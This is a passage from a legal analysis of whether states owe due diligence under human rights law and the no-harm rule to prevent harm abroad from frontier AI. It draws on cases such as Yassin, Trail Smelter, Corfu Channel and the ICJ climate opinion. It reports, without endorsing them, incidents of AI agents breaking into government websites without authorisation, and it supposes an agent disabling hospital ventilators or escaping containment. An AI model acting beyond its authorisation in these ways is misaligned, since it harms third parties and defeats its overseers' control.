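China regulates public AI services by law, while the United States relies mostly on voluntary commitments. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a security assessment and registration for services that can influence public opinion. This requirement is closer to prior approval than anything in American federal law. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also calls for monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

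The Measures leave a large gap for people abroad. They apply only to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a company keeps for internal use or offers only to foreigners. Much of the assessment concerns forbidden content, which has little to do with whether an agent could attack a hospital in Lima. The Measures also do not provide for warnings to foreign governments or remedies for foreign victims. China's government could no doubt stop a dangerous project without a specific law, but due diligence depends on whether a state uses its power, and outsiders have few ways to find out whether China does. China has signed but not ratified the ICCPR, so General Comment 36 is at most a standard for criticising China's conduct.

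### Whether voluntary commitments are enough

The American government could argue that the accord satisfies due diligence. Paragraph 18 of General Comment 36 refers to "appropriate laws or other measures", so not every precaution has to be a statute. A company that hires a good auditor may learn more about its models than a small public office could. Promises are also faster than legislation. The companies agreed to have auditors within about three months of signing, whereas much of the SAFE AI Act would need 18 months after Congress passed it.

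However, Article 6 requires that the law protect life, and the UN Human Rights Committee infers that states must have a legal framework for doing so. In paragraph 16, the Committee adds that procedures for activities that may cost lives, such as protocols for giving patients new drugs, "must be established by law" and have effective institutional safeguards. That sentence is in a passage on arbitrary killing, so a source state could argue that it does not apply here. The comparison with drugs still helps claimants, because few governments would let drug companies decide alone when a new drug is safe, even though the companies know their products best and have reasons not to harm their customers.

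The Committee's approach to deportation suggests a middle position. A state may sometimes rely on the receiving government's assurance that it will not kill the person being deported, but the assurance must be credible and effective, and the deporting state should be able to check that it is kept. Applied to AI, this approach would let a government rely on a developer's promise as long as the government could verify that the developer was keeping it and intervene if the developer broke it.

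By that standard the accord is a useful start but not enough. The auditors report to the company's board, and the accord does not require anyone to send their findings to the government. Developers that did not sign have made no commitments under it. More powerful models are also harder to oversee, according to Nat Purser, whose institute favours compulsory audits and who is quoted in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The signatories conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

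Whether voluntary measures are enough probably depends on timing. When a danger is new and poorly understood, a government can reasonably begin with them while it learns what to require. That excuse gets weaker with every incident report the government receives. By December 2026 the American government had received several and had itself called disclosure a national security obligation, so it would have difficulty explaining why there was still no penalty for failing to disclose.

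### What the affected state owes its own people

The first sentence of paragraph 22 requires states to take appropriate measures to protect people against deprivation of life by other states, international organisations and foreign corporations "operating within their territory" or in other areas under their jurisdiction. If an American developer sells its model to Peruvian hospitals, it is presumably operating in Peru, and Peru must supervise its work there. If the developer has no customers or staff in Peru and its AI agent breaks into Peruvian systems from abroad, it is a stretch to call that "operating" in Peru. Peru would still have a duty under paragraphs 18 and 21, which cover foreseeable threats from private parties generally.

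A state's duty to people on its own territory has a firmer legal basis than the source state's duty to foreigners, because nobody disputes that Peru, for example, has jurisdiction over patients in Lima. But Peru can't inspect a data centre in Texas, so its duty consists of what it can do at home. Hospitals need backup systems and staff who have practised working without a network. Health authorities need to detect an unusual outbreak early and have somewhere to send patients. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also requires a state that receives a warning to take all possible measures against the damage, which in practice means having an office that can act on a warning at any hour.

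A middle power can reasonably be expected to do more. Such a country, for example Australia or Spain, has money, an attractive market and some diplomatic influence, but little control over frontier development. It could require incident reports and independent tests before frontier models are sold to its hospitals and power companies, and employ people who understand the test results. General Comment 36 mentions none of these measures, but a government able to take them would have trouble arguing that it could do nothing.

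Even a well-equipped state depends on the source state's cooperation. Britain is an affected state when its AI Security Institute tests American models, as it does with many of the leading ones. The United States asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, then reversed that request in October 2026, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, which cites the Telegraph. If a close ally with a specialised institute can lose early access at Washington's request, a country without such an institute has little chance of getting early access alone. Several middle powers could share the cost of an institute and ask for access together, which would be harder for a source state to refuse.

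A source state might argue that Peru was to blame for deaths in Lima because it left its hospitals unprepared. Italy made a similar argument about Malta in the shipwreck case and still lost. The source state and Peru may both have failed in their duties, the source state by not supervising the developer and Peru by not preparing its hospitals.

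## Private companies, autonomous agents and causation

In the hospital case, no official of the source state had contact with the patients or the hospital's network. A company built the agent, and the agent selected the target. To connect the deaths to the government, the claimants can argue that the company's conduct counts as the state's own, which lawyers call attribution. Or they can accept that the conduct was private and blame the government for failing to prevent it.

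A claim would be stronger if the company's conduct could be attributed to the state. The state's duty to respect life would then apply, and the government could not defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care in supervising the company. Harold Koh's reading of the ICCPR would also be less of an obstacle, since he thought that the duty to respect rights can bind a state abroad. But attribution is hard to establish, and the conduct of most frontier developers is not attributable to a state.

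### When a company's conduct is the state's own

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted the usual rules on state responsibility in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). These articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally treat them as customary law. Under them, a state is responsible for its organs, such as its ministries and army, but ordinarily not for private companies.

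The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 24 (2017) on State obligations* summarises the exceptions. A company's conduct is the state's own if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The same is true if the company exercises governmental powers, either because the law grants them or because the proper authorities are absent. Private conduct also becomes the state's own if the state acknowledges and adopts it.

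A typical frontier developer chooses its own projects and sells to whoever will pay. A government does not instruct or control a developer merely by permitting it to train a model or by supporting it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed, trained and financed rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States because effective US control over the operations had not been proved. Cheap electricity for a data centre is a lesser form of support, so it would not make the developer's conduct attributable to the state.

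Some contracts would make a private company's conduct attributable to the state. An intelligence agency that hires a developer to break into a foreign network has instructed the developer to do so, and the break-in is the state's act. A ministry that buys a thousand chatbot subscriptions has not instructed anyone to do anything harmful. The International Law Commission's commentary treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the government uses its ownership to direct the conduct in question or the company exercises public powers, so an accident at a state-owned laboratory would not automatically be the state's conduct.

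Delegation would matter if a statute let private evaluators approve or block models, because a careless approval would then be an exercise of public power. The auditors under the White House accord have no such power. To adopt private conduct as its own, a state must do more than praise it. Iran became responsible for the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran when its leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. A government would do something similar if it learned that a developer's AI agent was occupying a foreign ministry's servers and ordered the company to keep it there.

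State responsibility is clearest in military use. Soldiers are state organs, so an unlawful strike is the state's act even if a private company wrote the targeting software. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin argues that responsibility can begin before the system is used, because developing or buying it is also an act of the state. In her view, a government that buys a system must ask the supplier for information and test the product, and wilful blindness is no excuse.

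If the American government decides which companies may use the newest models, as CNBC reported in July, each approval is an official act for which the government is responsible. But approving a customer does not direct what the model does next, so the claimants in the hospital case would still have to show that the government failed to protect the patients.

### Two Quebec companies in the West Bank

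Yassin v. Canada was the first individual complaint in which the Human Rights Committee had to consider a state's responsibility for what its companies did abroad. The complaint concerned Bil'in, a Palestinian village in the occupied West Bank. In 1991 Israel declared some of the village's land "State land", and builders later put up a settlement neighbourhood on about 70 hectares, roughly a quarter of the village's historical municipal land. The villagers had grazed sheep and goats and grown olives there. They said that Green Park International and Green Mount International, both incorporated in Quebec, were two of the main companies building the neighbourhood and selling its flats.

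The villagers first went to court in Israel, where they got the route of the separation barrier changed and recovered some land, but the settlement stayed. They then sued the companies in Quebec, where the courts declined to hear the case because they considered Israel's courts better placed. In 2013 the villagers complained to the Committee that Canada had neither regulated the companies properly nor provided a remedy. They relied on rights including free movement, home and culture, but not the right to life.

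Canada replied that the villagers had never been within its jurisdiction. The companies' president had sworn that the companies were incorporated in Canada only for Israeli tax reasons and had no assets there. Canada also cited the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, whose commentary says that human rights law does not generally require states to regulate their companies' activities abroad.

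Canada won, but the claimants' principle survived. In the UN Human Rights Committee's *Decision adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2017), the members accepted that a state must sometimes ensure that enterprises under its jurisdiction do not impair ICCPR rights through their activities abroad, particularly where the alleged violations are as serious as these. They declared the complaint inadmissible because the villagers had not sufficiently substantiated the link between Canada's obligations, the companies' actions and the harm. The Committee lacked information about four things:

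- the Canadian rules that governed the companies, and Canada's capacity to regulate what they did
- the companies' exact role in building the settlement
- the effect of their actions on the villagers' rights
- what Canada could reasonably have known, including whether the consequences were foreseeable

It seems harsh to expect farmers to document Canada's regulations for the Committee when Canada was a party to the case. About three years later, in the shipwreck case, the Committee treated Italy's failure to explain itself as a point against Italy. A claimant in an AI case would prefer that approach but should prepare for the one in Yassin. The list above is a good guide to what evidence to collect.

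The AI claimant has a better case on the facts than the villagers did. A frontier developer usually has its head office and engineers in the source state, and often its data centres too, so the connection is more than a tax arrangement. The dangerous work also happens there, whereas the villagers' case concerned building sites in the West Bank. A source state would answer that the villagers' complaint failed and that the Committee accepted a principle without applying it. A government that loses before the Committee can also still disagree with it. Department of Justice Canada's *International Human Rights Complaints* describes the views of UN committees as non-binding, though Canada says it considers adverse ones in good faith.

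Two members of the UN Human Rights Committee, Olivier de Frouville and Yadh Ben Achour, agreed with the result but thought that the majority had confused jurisdiction with due diligence. In an opinion annexed to the decision, they argued that a duty to regulate companies does not by itself bring the companies' foreign victims within the state's jurisdiction. They would find jurisdiction where the state has an effective capacity to regulate the business and *actual* knowledge of its activities and their necessary and foreseeable consequences. A state that hosts frontier developers plainly has the capacity. The knowledge requirement is harder on claimants, because it would favour a government that had never asked its developers for their test results.

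### General Comment 24

The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights adopted its general comment about a month before the decision in Yassin. It monitors the ICCPR's sister treaty, which covers rights such as health, housing and work. This matters for frontier AI because China has ratified that treaty but the United States has only signed it, the reverse of their positions on the ICCPR. A claim would have to concern the right to health, but an outbreak or an attack on a hospital affects health as well as life.

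Because this treaty has no general clause limiting its duties to people within a state's territory or jurisdiction, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights infers that the duties extend abroad. A state must take steps to prevent and redress harm abroad by businesses it can control, including those with their headquarters or main place of business on its territory. It breaches this duty if it fails to take reasonable measures that could have prevented the harm. It can be responsible even if other causes contributed, and even if it did not foresee the violation, as long as the violation was reasonably foreseeable. A government that never asked for test results would be more likely to be held responsible under this rule than under the two members' test in Yassin.

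The Committee's examples of failing to protect people include lowering the criteria for approving new medicines and exempting certain projects from protective laws. A claimant could compare either with a decision to let developers skip a safety test. The Committee also wants states to make companies use their best efforts to ensure that their subsidiaries and business partners, wherever located, respect rights. This requirement would cover a foreign hospital chain that licenses a model from its developer. It would be harder to apply to published weights, because a firm that downloads them may never have dealt with the developer. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, that company's liability is fairly clear, but it is unsettled whether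 the American developer is also liable.

This general comment, like others, is not binding, and Canada's quotation from the Guiding Principles is a fair reply to it. The two members in Yassin answered that states can have duties under a particular treaty even if they have no *general* duty.

### Agents that nobody instructed

Boutin points out that attribution under the International Law Commission's rules always presupposes an act or omission by human beings, alone or in groups. If an AI agent attacks a hospital on its own initiative, the attack is not in itself such an act.

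Whether an AI agent's actions can be attributed to anyone hardly matters when the claim is that a state failed to protect life. The breach is the human officials' omission. The agent is part of the danger they failed to control, like the methane at the Ümraniye rubbish tip in Öneryıldız v. Turkey, where the European Court of Human Rights did not have to attribute the explosion to anyone.

It does matter when the government runs the agent itself. If a ministry's agent, while defending its network, disabled a foreign hospital's servers because it mistook them for an attacker's, Boutin would focus on the officials who decided to deploy the agent and set its limits. She takes the same approach to air defence systems that fire automatically. Where an operator formally approves each step but can't keep up with the machine, she gives more weight to the decision to deploy it than to the operator's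 approval.

Boutin finds it harder to say what would happen with future systems so independent that no human choice explains what they do. A court might treat such a system as acting on the state's instructions, and also apply the rule that a state is responsible for officials who exceed their orders. Boutin is wary of this because it treats software as something like a legal person. Another difficulty is that the rule covers state organs and bodies with public powers, but not private persons who act on instructions. A simpler approach is to ask who switched the system on and what they knew about it. On that approach she finds no gap in state responsibility for military AI, which seems right for any system that officials chose to deploy.

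A source state would put more weight on the agent's unpredictability. Tran argues that even sophisticated risk assessments can't reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system. The state could argue that if the developer did not foresee the attack, an inspector would not have foreseen it either.

The answer depends on how precisely one has to foresee the harm. The Turkish experts could not have predicted the day of the explosion or which houses it would bury, but they had described the kind of accident that happened. Claimants can make the same argument about an agent that finds an unexpected way into a hospital. However, they can't rely on a warning that AI might do *something* unexpected, because that would make every harm foreseeable and the requirement meaningless. Perhaps the best rule is that a kind of behaviour becomes foreseeable once similar systems have shown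 it in tests or in use. After the incidents of 2026, this would include break-ins by agents under test, but not a harm that nobody had seen or described.

Unpredictability also affects which precautions are reasonable. Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* describes some agents as "difficult to predict or control". A regulator who can't predict what an agent will try can still limit what the agent can reach, for example by keeping it off the internet during tests. A government that knows agents are unpredictable therefore has a reason to insist on containment and a weak excuse for not doing so.

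If the government and the developer took every reasonable precaution and the agent escaped anyway, the victims would have no claim for a failure of due diligence. Strict liability would help them, because it makes someone pay for the harm however careful they were. Boutin thinks states should discuss it for military AI, but accepts that it would require new rules.

### A lost chance of prevention

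Suppose an inspection had an 80% chance of finding the fault in the agent, and the developer's repair then had a 50% chance of working. The inspection would have given the patients a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of being saved. Under a "but for" test, the claimants must show that the patients would probably have lived if the government had done its duty. The claimants would lose, because the patients would probably have died even with an inspection.

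Human rights courts do not generally demand this much to establish a breach. In E. and Others v. the United Kingdom (2002), about children whose stepfather abused them while the authorities failed to intervene, the European Court held that a state is responsible if it failed to take reasonable measures that had a "real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". It used the same test in the case of the older Swiss women. A 40% chance is surely a real prospect. General Comment 24 sets a similar standard, referring to measures that "could have prevented" the event.

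The International Court of Justice took a similar view of the Srebrenica genocide in 2007. It held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide, whether or not its best efforts would have succeeded. But it refused financial compensation because nobody had shown with enough certainty that those efforts would have averted the killings. A lost chance may therefore prove a breach without entitling the victims to compensation. Some national courts, notably in France, compensate the lost chance itself, so the loss of a 40% chance of survival would bring 40% of full damages.

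The ICJ's climate opinion treated state responsibility and reparation as separate questions. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) quotes the Court as saying that a state may be responsible for failing to take "the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit private companies' emissions. Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change* reports that the Court required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the harm for reparation, but applied that standard flexibly where many emitters had contributed.

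A claim brought before anyone has died avoids much of this difficulty. Boutin notes that a state can be responsible without causing any damage, so the claimants only need to show that the state's omission exposed them to a danger that reasonable care would have reduced.

Proof is still a practical problem because the developer holds the agent's logs. Tran observes that opaque systems and long supply chains also put claimants at a disadvantage. Under some reforms she discusses, an AI system would be presumed defective unless the company proved otherwise. A human rights body could apply the same idea to a government that failed to preserve the logs or refused to produce them.

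### If another country would build it anyway

The source state might also argue that strict rules would have achieved nothing, because another country would have built the same system.

After an actual attack, it is a poor defence to say that a foreign laboratory might have built a similar agent, because this agent shut down the ventilators and a better inspection might have stopped it. The argument is stronger against people who want a court to halt frontier development in advance, since they may face the same danger from abroad even if they win.

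Judges have often heard this argument in climate cases and have mostly rejected it. In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), the American government argued that growing emissions from China and India would cancel out any reduction at home. The US Supreme Court replied that a domestic reduction would slow the global increase whatever happened elsewhere. In the Urgenda case (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court held that each country must do its part, even if its share of global emissions is small. In the Swiss women's case, the European Court held that a state's duty depends on its own capabilities, not on what other states do.

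Fossil fuel producers make a closer version of the argument, that customers would simply buy from someone else. An Australian judge rejected it when he refused permission for the Rocky Hill coal mine in 2019, partly because nobody had proved that another mine would take its place. A Dutch appeal court was more sympathetic to Shell in 2024. One reason it gave for not ordering Shell to cut its customers' emissions by a fixed percentage was that Shell could comply by giving up its trade in other producers' fuel, and competitors would take over that trade without any fall in emissions. (Milieudefensie, the group that sued Shell, appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.)

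AI claimants can't fully rely on the emissions cases. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to the warming, so cutting one country's emissions helps even if no other country follows. The risk from dangerous models doesn't accumulate in the same way. If terrorists can already get good help with a pathogen from one country's published model, keeping a second model from them may make little difference. The Shell ruling is a better comparison because it concerned substitution.

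But the source state would have to prove that the substitute would appear about as soon and with safeguards no better. A year's delay could help a great deal if hospitals used it to prepare. The argument is also a problem when two countries host most of the developers, since each could excuse itself by pointing to the other and neither would have any duty. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice answered a similar difficulty by observing that several states together might prevent what one state could not.

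A more serious version of the argument is that slowing a careful developer would let a careless one take the lead. If that were true, a unilateral ban might endanger the people who asked for it, and a court would probably leave the decision to the government. But the argument would not excuse a failure to inspect the careful developer, keep its agents contained or warn a foreign hospital, because none of these steps requires giving up the lead.

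### Several developers in several states

Suppose that a terrorist group used an American model to plan an attack and a Chinese one to solve a laboratory problem, and that each government had ignored clear warnings about its own developer. Under general principles, each state is responsible for its own failure and cannot defend itself by proving that the other also failed. The Committee on the Rights of the Child took the same view of emissions in *Sacchi*.

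Dividing responsibility for the harm is harder. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice considered it scientifically possible to quantify a single state's contribution to global emissions, according to Slaughter and May's *ICJ advisory opinion on States' climate-related obligations*. Judge Nolte cautioned in a separate declaration that science cannot determine the extent of wrongfulness. For AI, nobody can even say what percentage of an outbreak came from each model.

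One solution is to make each state liable for the whole loss and let the states divide the cost among themselves, as long as the victims do not recover twice. Some authority supports this. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay for all the damage Britain claimed from the mines in the Corfu Channel, because Albania had known about the mines and failed to warn the ships. The court had not found that Albania laid them. The International Law Commission's commentary supports the same approach where a state's wrong combines with another cause, unless part of the harm is separately traceable to that state.

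The Human Rights Committee has not said whether it would follow this approach, and Andreas Zimmermann criticized the shipwreck decision for leaving this open. The approach would help a family that could bring a claim against only one of the states. But a state whose developer contributed little to the harm would object to paying full compensation, especially if the other state's developer had published its model's weights without any safeguards.

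## The separate rule against cross-border harm between states

Under the no-harm rule, a state must take due care to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm in other states. States owe this duty to each other, so the government of the woman who died in the outbreak would have a simpler complaint than her family does. It would not have to show that the source state had any power over her. The rule is also customary law, so it binds both the United States and China, whichever human rights treaties they have ratified.

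### A smelter and a minefield

*'Cyber Due Diligence'* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) traces the no-harm rule back at least to a 1941 arbitration decision between the United States and Canada. Between the world wars, a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide down the Columbia valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees. The United States complained, and the two governments went to arbitration. The arbitrators ruled that every state must protect other states from harm by private persons within its jurisdiction. "Jurisdiction" here means authority over the polluter, which Canada plainly had, and the arbitrators did not ask whether Canada had any authority over the American farmers.

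The International Court of Justice stated a related principle in the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Albania denied knowing about the mines, but the Court inferred that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, because Albania had kept a close watch on the channel. The Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory "for acts contrary to the rights of other States".

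Coco and de Souza Dias distinguish the Corfu Channel principle from the no-harm rule, though lawyers often treat them as one, and the difference matters for AI. The Corfu Channel principle covers acts that infringe another state's rights, even if they cause no physical damage. It applies once the territorial state knows or should have known of the act, but the state breaches it only when the harm happens. The no-harm rule requires significant harm, or a risk of it, but the activity can be lawful, as training a frontier model normally is.

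### How strict due diligence is

Both rules require due diligence, and the United States once argued for a demanding version of it. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which raided American merchant ships for the Confederacy. The United States held Britain responsible for letting the ship leave. The International Law Commission (2001) recounts that the United States wanted diligence "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject" and to the power of the state exercising it. Britain thought a government need only take the care it ordinarily takes in its domestic affairs. The arbitrators seem to have preferred the American definition. A government that hosts frontier AI developers has a great deal of power over a subject of great magnitude, so Peru could now use the American argument against the United States.

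In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice set out the due diligence standard in much more detail. According to Columbia Law School's *Doing the utmost* (2025), the judges held that due diligence only measures how well a state has performed some other duty, so a claimant has to name that duty first. The test is objective. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had already said in 2024 that due diligence does not depend largely on the state's own discretion and can be "highly demanding".

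The Court expects a state to have legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and to monitor private as well as public operators. Columbia Law School adds that states must actively seek scientific information, and that the standard can rise as knowledge improves. Courts also consider non-binding international standards when deciding how much care a state should have taken. The White House accord appears weak by this measure because it has no means of enforcement.

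For climate change, the Court called the standard stringent. Claimants would like an equally stringent standard for AI, on the ground that the possible harm is at least as grave. A source state would answer that the judges had decades of agreed science and several treaties to work from. That answer is fair for human extinction but weaker for cyberattacks, where the disclosed incidents leave less room for scientific disagreement. The duty to seek information does not depend on consensus, since a government has most to learn where the experts disagree.

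The opinion may also widen the group of states that can complain. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains that the Court considered the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm to the climate system to be *erga omnes*, meaning each state owes it to the international community as a whole. If the same were true of AI, a government could object to another state's carelessness before its own people had suffered. But the Court was discussing a shared atmosphere, which a pandemic resembles more than an attack on one hospital does.

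### Small chances of disaster

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm are the most useful text for people worried about catastrophe. They are separate from its articles on state responsibility, which concern attribution. States have not turned the prevention articles into a treaty, so they matter mainly as evidence of customary law.

The articles cover activities that involve a "risk of causing significant transboundary harm". They define this risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that the threshold depends on the combined effect of an accident's probability and the damage it would do. A very low probability of merely significant harm does not count. "Significant" has the same undemanding meaning as in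 *Sacchi*, the children's climate case.

In right-to-life cases, courts look for a danger that is specific and already present, and they consider each complainant separately. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an outbreak that would kill a million people in a country of ten million. The expected toll is 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 deaths. But each resident's chance of dying is 1/10,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 100,000, and a human rights court would be unlikely to call that a real and immediate risk to her life. Under the rule against cross-border harm, her government could base a complaint on the same unlikely disaster, because it complains for the whole country.

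The Commission did not set a minimum probability or require anyone to multiply probability by severity. It also defined risk objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known at the time. This helps claimants when a government or a developer has underestimated a danger, because the risk does not depend on their estimate. It helps less with loss of control over AI, because properly informed observers disagree about whether the chance is small or practically zero.

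Two further points in the commentary apply well to AI. A state must keep looking for activities that carry such a risk, including ones it does not yet recognise as dangerous. An activity can also become risky after it starts. The International Law Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous, and adds that new scientific knowledge may reveal an unnoticed weakness. Similarly, an AI model that passed its tests may become risky when somebody later finds a way around its safeguards.

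The Commission considered listing the activities the articles would cover but decided against it, partly because technology changes quickly and would soon make any list out of date. So the fact that the articles don't mention software doesn't show that they exclude it.

### Harm through physical consequences

The articles could also exclude much of AI, because they apply only to activities that may cause harm "through their physical consequences". The International Law Commission wanted to keep out monetary and social policies, since a rise in one country's interest rates can hurt its neighbours. But its explanation restricts the articles more than that purpose required. The activity must itself have a physical quality, and the harm must follow from that quality by a law of nature, without an intervening policy decision.

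Its example is a stockpile of weapons. An accidental explosion would be a physical consequence of storing them, since explosives are by nature liable to explode. Their later use in a war would not be a consequence of storing them, because a government has to decide to fight.

The agent that shuts down a foreign hospital's ventilators is closer to the accidental explosion. Nobody decided to attack the hospital, and the patients die because a machine stops pushing air into their lungs. A source state would object that the deaths result from what the software did, not from any physical property of the server it ran on, such as heat or toxicity. The claimants could reply that computation is a physical process and that the signal caused the ventilators to stop as surely as a chemical causes a burn. This reply has some force, but it would make nearly every human activity physical, so the limit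 would exclude almost nothing. A reasonable compromise would be to ask whether the harm in the affected state is physical and whether it came about without a new human decision. The hospital case passes this test, but an agent that wiped a foreign bank's records would fail it because even a large financial loss is not physical harm.

The outbreak case is harder to fit under this rule. A pandemic is clearly physical harm, but the terrorist's decision comes between the model and the deaths, much as the decision to go to war comes between a stockpile and its use. A claimant might point out that the Commission excluded *policy* decisions and that a terrorist does not make policy, but that seems a weak basis for such a large claim.

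The articles fit the dangers of AI rather awkwardly. Their definition of risk suits a small chance of catastrophe, but their physical limit means they cover accidents better than misuse. They best fit an AI agent that escapes by itself and kills people, which is the danger whose evidence is most disputed at the catastrophic end.

An affected state could argue that the limit applies only to the articles. The Commission adopted it to keep the project manageable and did not claim that customary law has the same limit. But most precedents for the no-harm rule involve smoke, water or chemicals, and a source state could fairly ask for one that does not.

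### The dispute over cyber harm

States have argued for years about similar questions over hacking. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts recommended that states "should not knowingly allow their territory" to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving computers, but called this a voluntary, non-binding norm. The second *Tallinn Manual*, a guide by independent experts to the law on cyber operations, treats such a rule as already binding.

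Coco and de Souza Dias think both sides ask the wrong question, because no special rule of cyber due diligence is needed. They argue that general rules of international law apply to every kind of activity unless states have made an exception, and that states have made none for computers. In their view, the Corfu Channel principle, the no-harm rule, human rights law and the law of armed conflict form a "patchwork" that already requires states to take reasonable care. They cite France, Finland, Australia, Japan, the Netherlands and about ten other states as having accepted some version of the duty, and acknowledge that Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have rejected or questioned it.

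Kenny (2023) gives the main reply in *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law*. He argues that due diligence obligations belong to particular rules and that nobody can derive new ones from due diligence in general. He finds too little state practice, and too little sign that states feel legally bound, to support a customary duty in cyberspace. He thinks the scholars who assert such a duty are describing the law they want.

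Both articles treat due diligence as a standard that belongs to other rules, and the International Court of Justice has since taken the same position. They differ over how to interpret states' silence about a new technology. Coco and de Souza Dias hold that an old rule covers the technology until states say otherwise, whereas Kenny wants evidence that states have accepted a binding duty there. The first view seems better as a general approach, because under the second the Trail Smelter arbitrators would have needed a custom specific to smelters. But governments are arguably not silent when they discuss a duty at the United Nations and deliberately label it voluntary.

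Which states have taken each side also matters for AI, because Britain, a sceptic, is a source state, while most of the supporters would be affected states. The United States listed "cybersecurity due diligence" in 2011 as an *emerging* norm, which suggests that it did not yet consider the norm binding. Some governments may also hesitate to accept a binding duty because breaching it would give an injured state grounds for countermeasures, meaning retaliation that would otherwise be unlawful. Leaving the matter unsettled is also dangerous. The abstract of *Back to the Roots*, an article on neutrality and cyber due diligence, warns that a crisis could escalate if the victim of an attack and the state it passed through disagree about what that state had to do.

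### What lawyers say about AI agents

This dispute also applies to AI agents that act online. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, which presents the work of the non-profit Partnership on AI, says that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory. This duty would cover harm to private companies and individuals abroad as well as to states, whether an agent malfunctioned or somebody misused it. The qualifier "arguably" is justified, because the claim is strong for an agent that causes physical damage but much weaker for one that spreads false stories. The article also concedes that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and that agents may be unpredictable.

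By autumn 2026, the incidents had affected governments. Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2 October 2026) mentions reports that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation. Other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board.

Van Benthem is mainly concerned with a state's own use of AI. She imagines a government's defensive system mounting an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty without its operators' knowledge, and asks whether a state can violate sovereignty unintentionally. She assumes that respect for sovereignty is a binding obligation, which some lawyers dispute. Intent is much less of a problem when a private developer runs the agent, because the host state's fault is then carelessness, and Canada likewise did not intend the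 crop damage in the Trail Smelter case.

Australia would have a respectable complaint. It has said that a state with sovereignty over objects and activities on its territory must ensure that nobody uses them to harm other states. An intrusion into a government website is arguably contrary to Australia's rights, so it might come under the Corfu Channel principle even if it caused no damage. The no-harm rule requires significant harm, which Australia would struggle to show. Australia would also have to show that the American government knew, or should have known, what the agent was doing.

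That last requirement may be easier to meet than it looks. *The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026) presents monitoring as part of the duty to prevent cross-border cyber harm, which fits the Commission's view that states must look for dangerous activities. If this is right, a government could not defend itself by saying that it had never inspected its developers. But a duty to monitor need not mean watching every agent constantly, and a government that read every message on its networks would violate other rights.

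In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, written in September, Koh and Walton (2026) respond to technology companies' own warnings by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. (Koh wrote the 2010 memorandum on the ICCPR.) Their call is compatible with existing law being useful. The no-harm rule requires a government to take appropriate measures, but a treaty could specify which tests to run and whom to contact when a model escapes.

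### What the human rights claim adds

If the affected state has a claim that avoids the problem of jurisdiction entirely, why should the family rely on human rights?

Governments do not always want to bring a claim. The farmers near Trail depended on the US government to take up their case, and a government today might keep quiet because it needs American weapons or early access to American models. It might also settle the dispute and keep the money. A human rights duty is owed to the woman herself, so her government cannot waive it, and her family can ask for an investigation and a remedy of their own. They can also turn to human rights bodies, which have experience examining how officials acted before a particular person died.

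The International Law Commission describes its threshold for cross-border harm as a way to balance the interests of the states concerned, and the source state's interests include its industry's profits. Under the right to life, by contrast, one foreseeable death that reasonable measures would have prevented can be enough for a violation. The human rights claim also isn't limited to harm transmitted physically, so it doesn't matter whether a chemical or software caused the patients' deaths.

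The family's case is weaker in other respects. It must establish jurisdiction, and it has no ICCPR claim against China. The right-to-life cases also have no equivalent of the Commission's category of risks with a low probability of disaster.

A human rights body such as the Human Rights Committee could borrow that definition and treat a small chance of an enormous disaster as a "reasonably foreseeable" threat to life. Coco and de Souza Dias think that different duties of care can apply at the same time and help interpret one another, and the Inter-American Court based much of its 2017 opinion on the law between states. The Committee would still have to decide who counts as a victim when the threat is to all eight billion people.

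## Who could bring a claim, against whom and where

The family of the woman who died in the outbreak may have a good legal claim but no court or other body that can hear it. Which bodies can hear the claim depends mainly on whose jurisdiction the source state has accepted, and much less on where the victims live. A family in Nairobi can complain to the Human Rights Committee about Canada, which has accepted such complaints, although Kenya never has. The family can't complain to the Committee about the United States, because it hasn't accepted them either.

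### What eight governments have accepted

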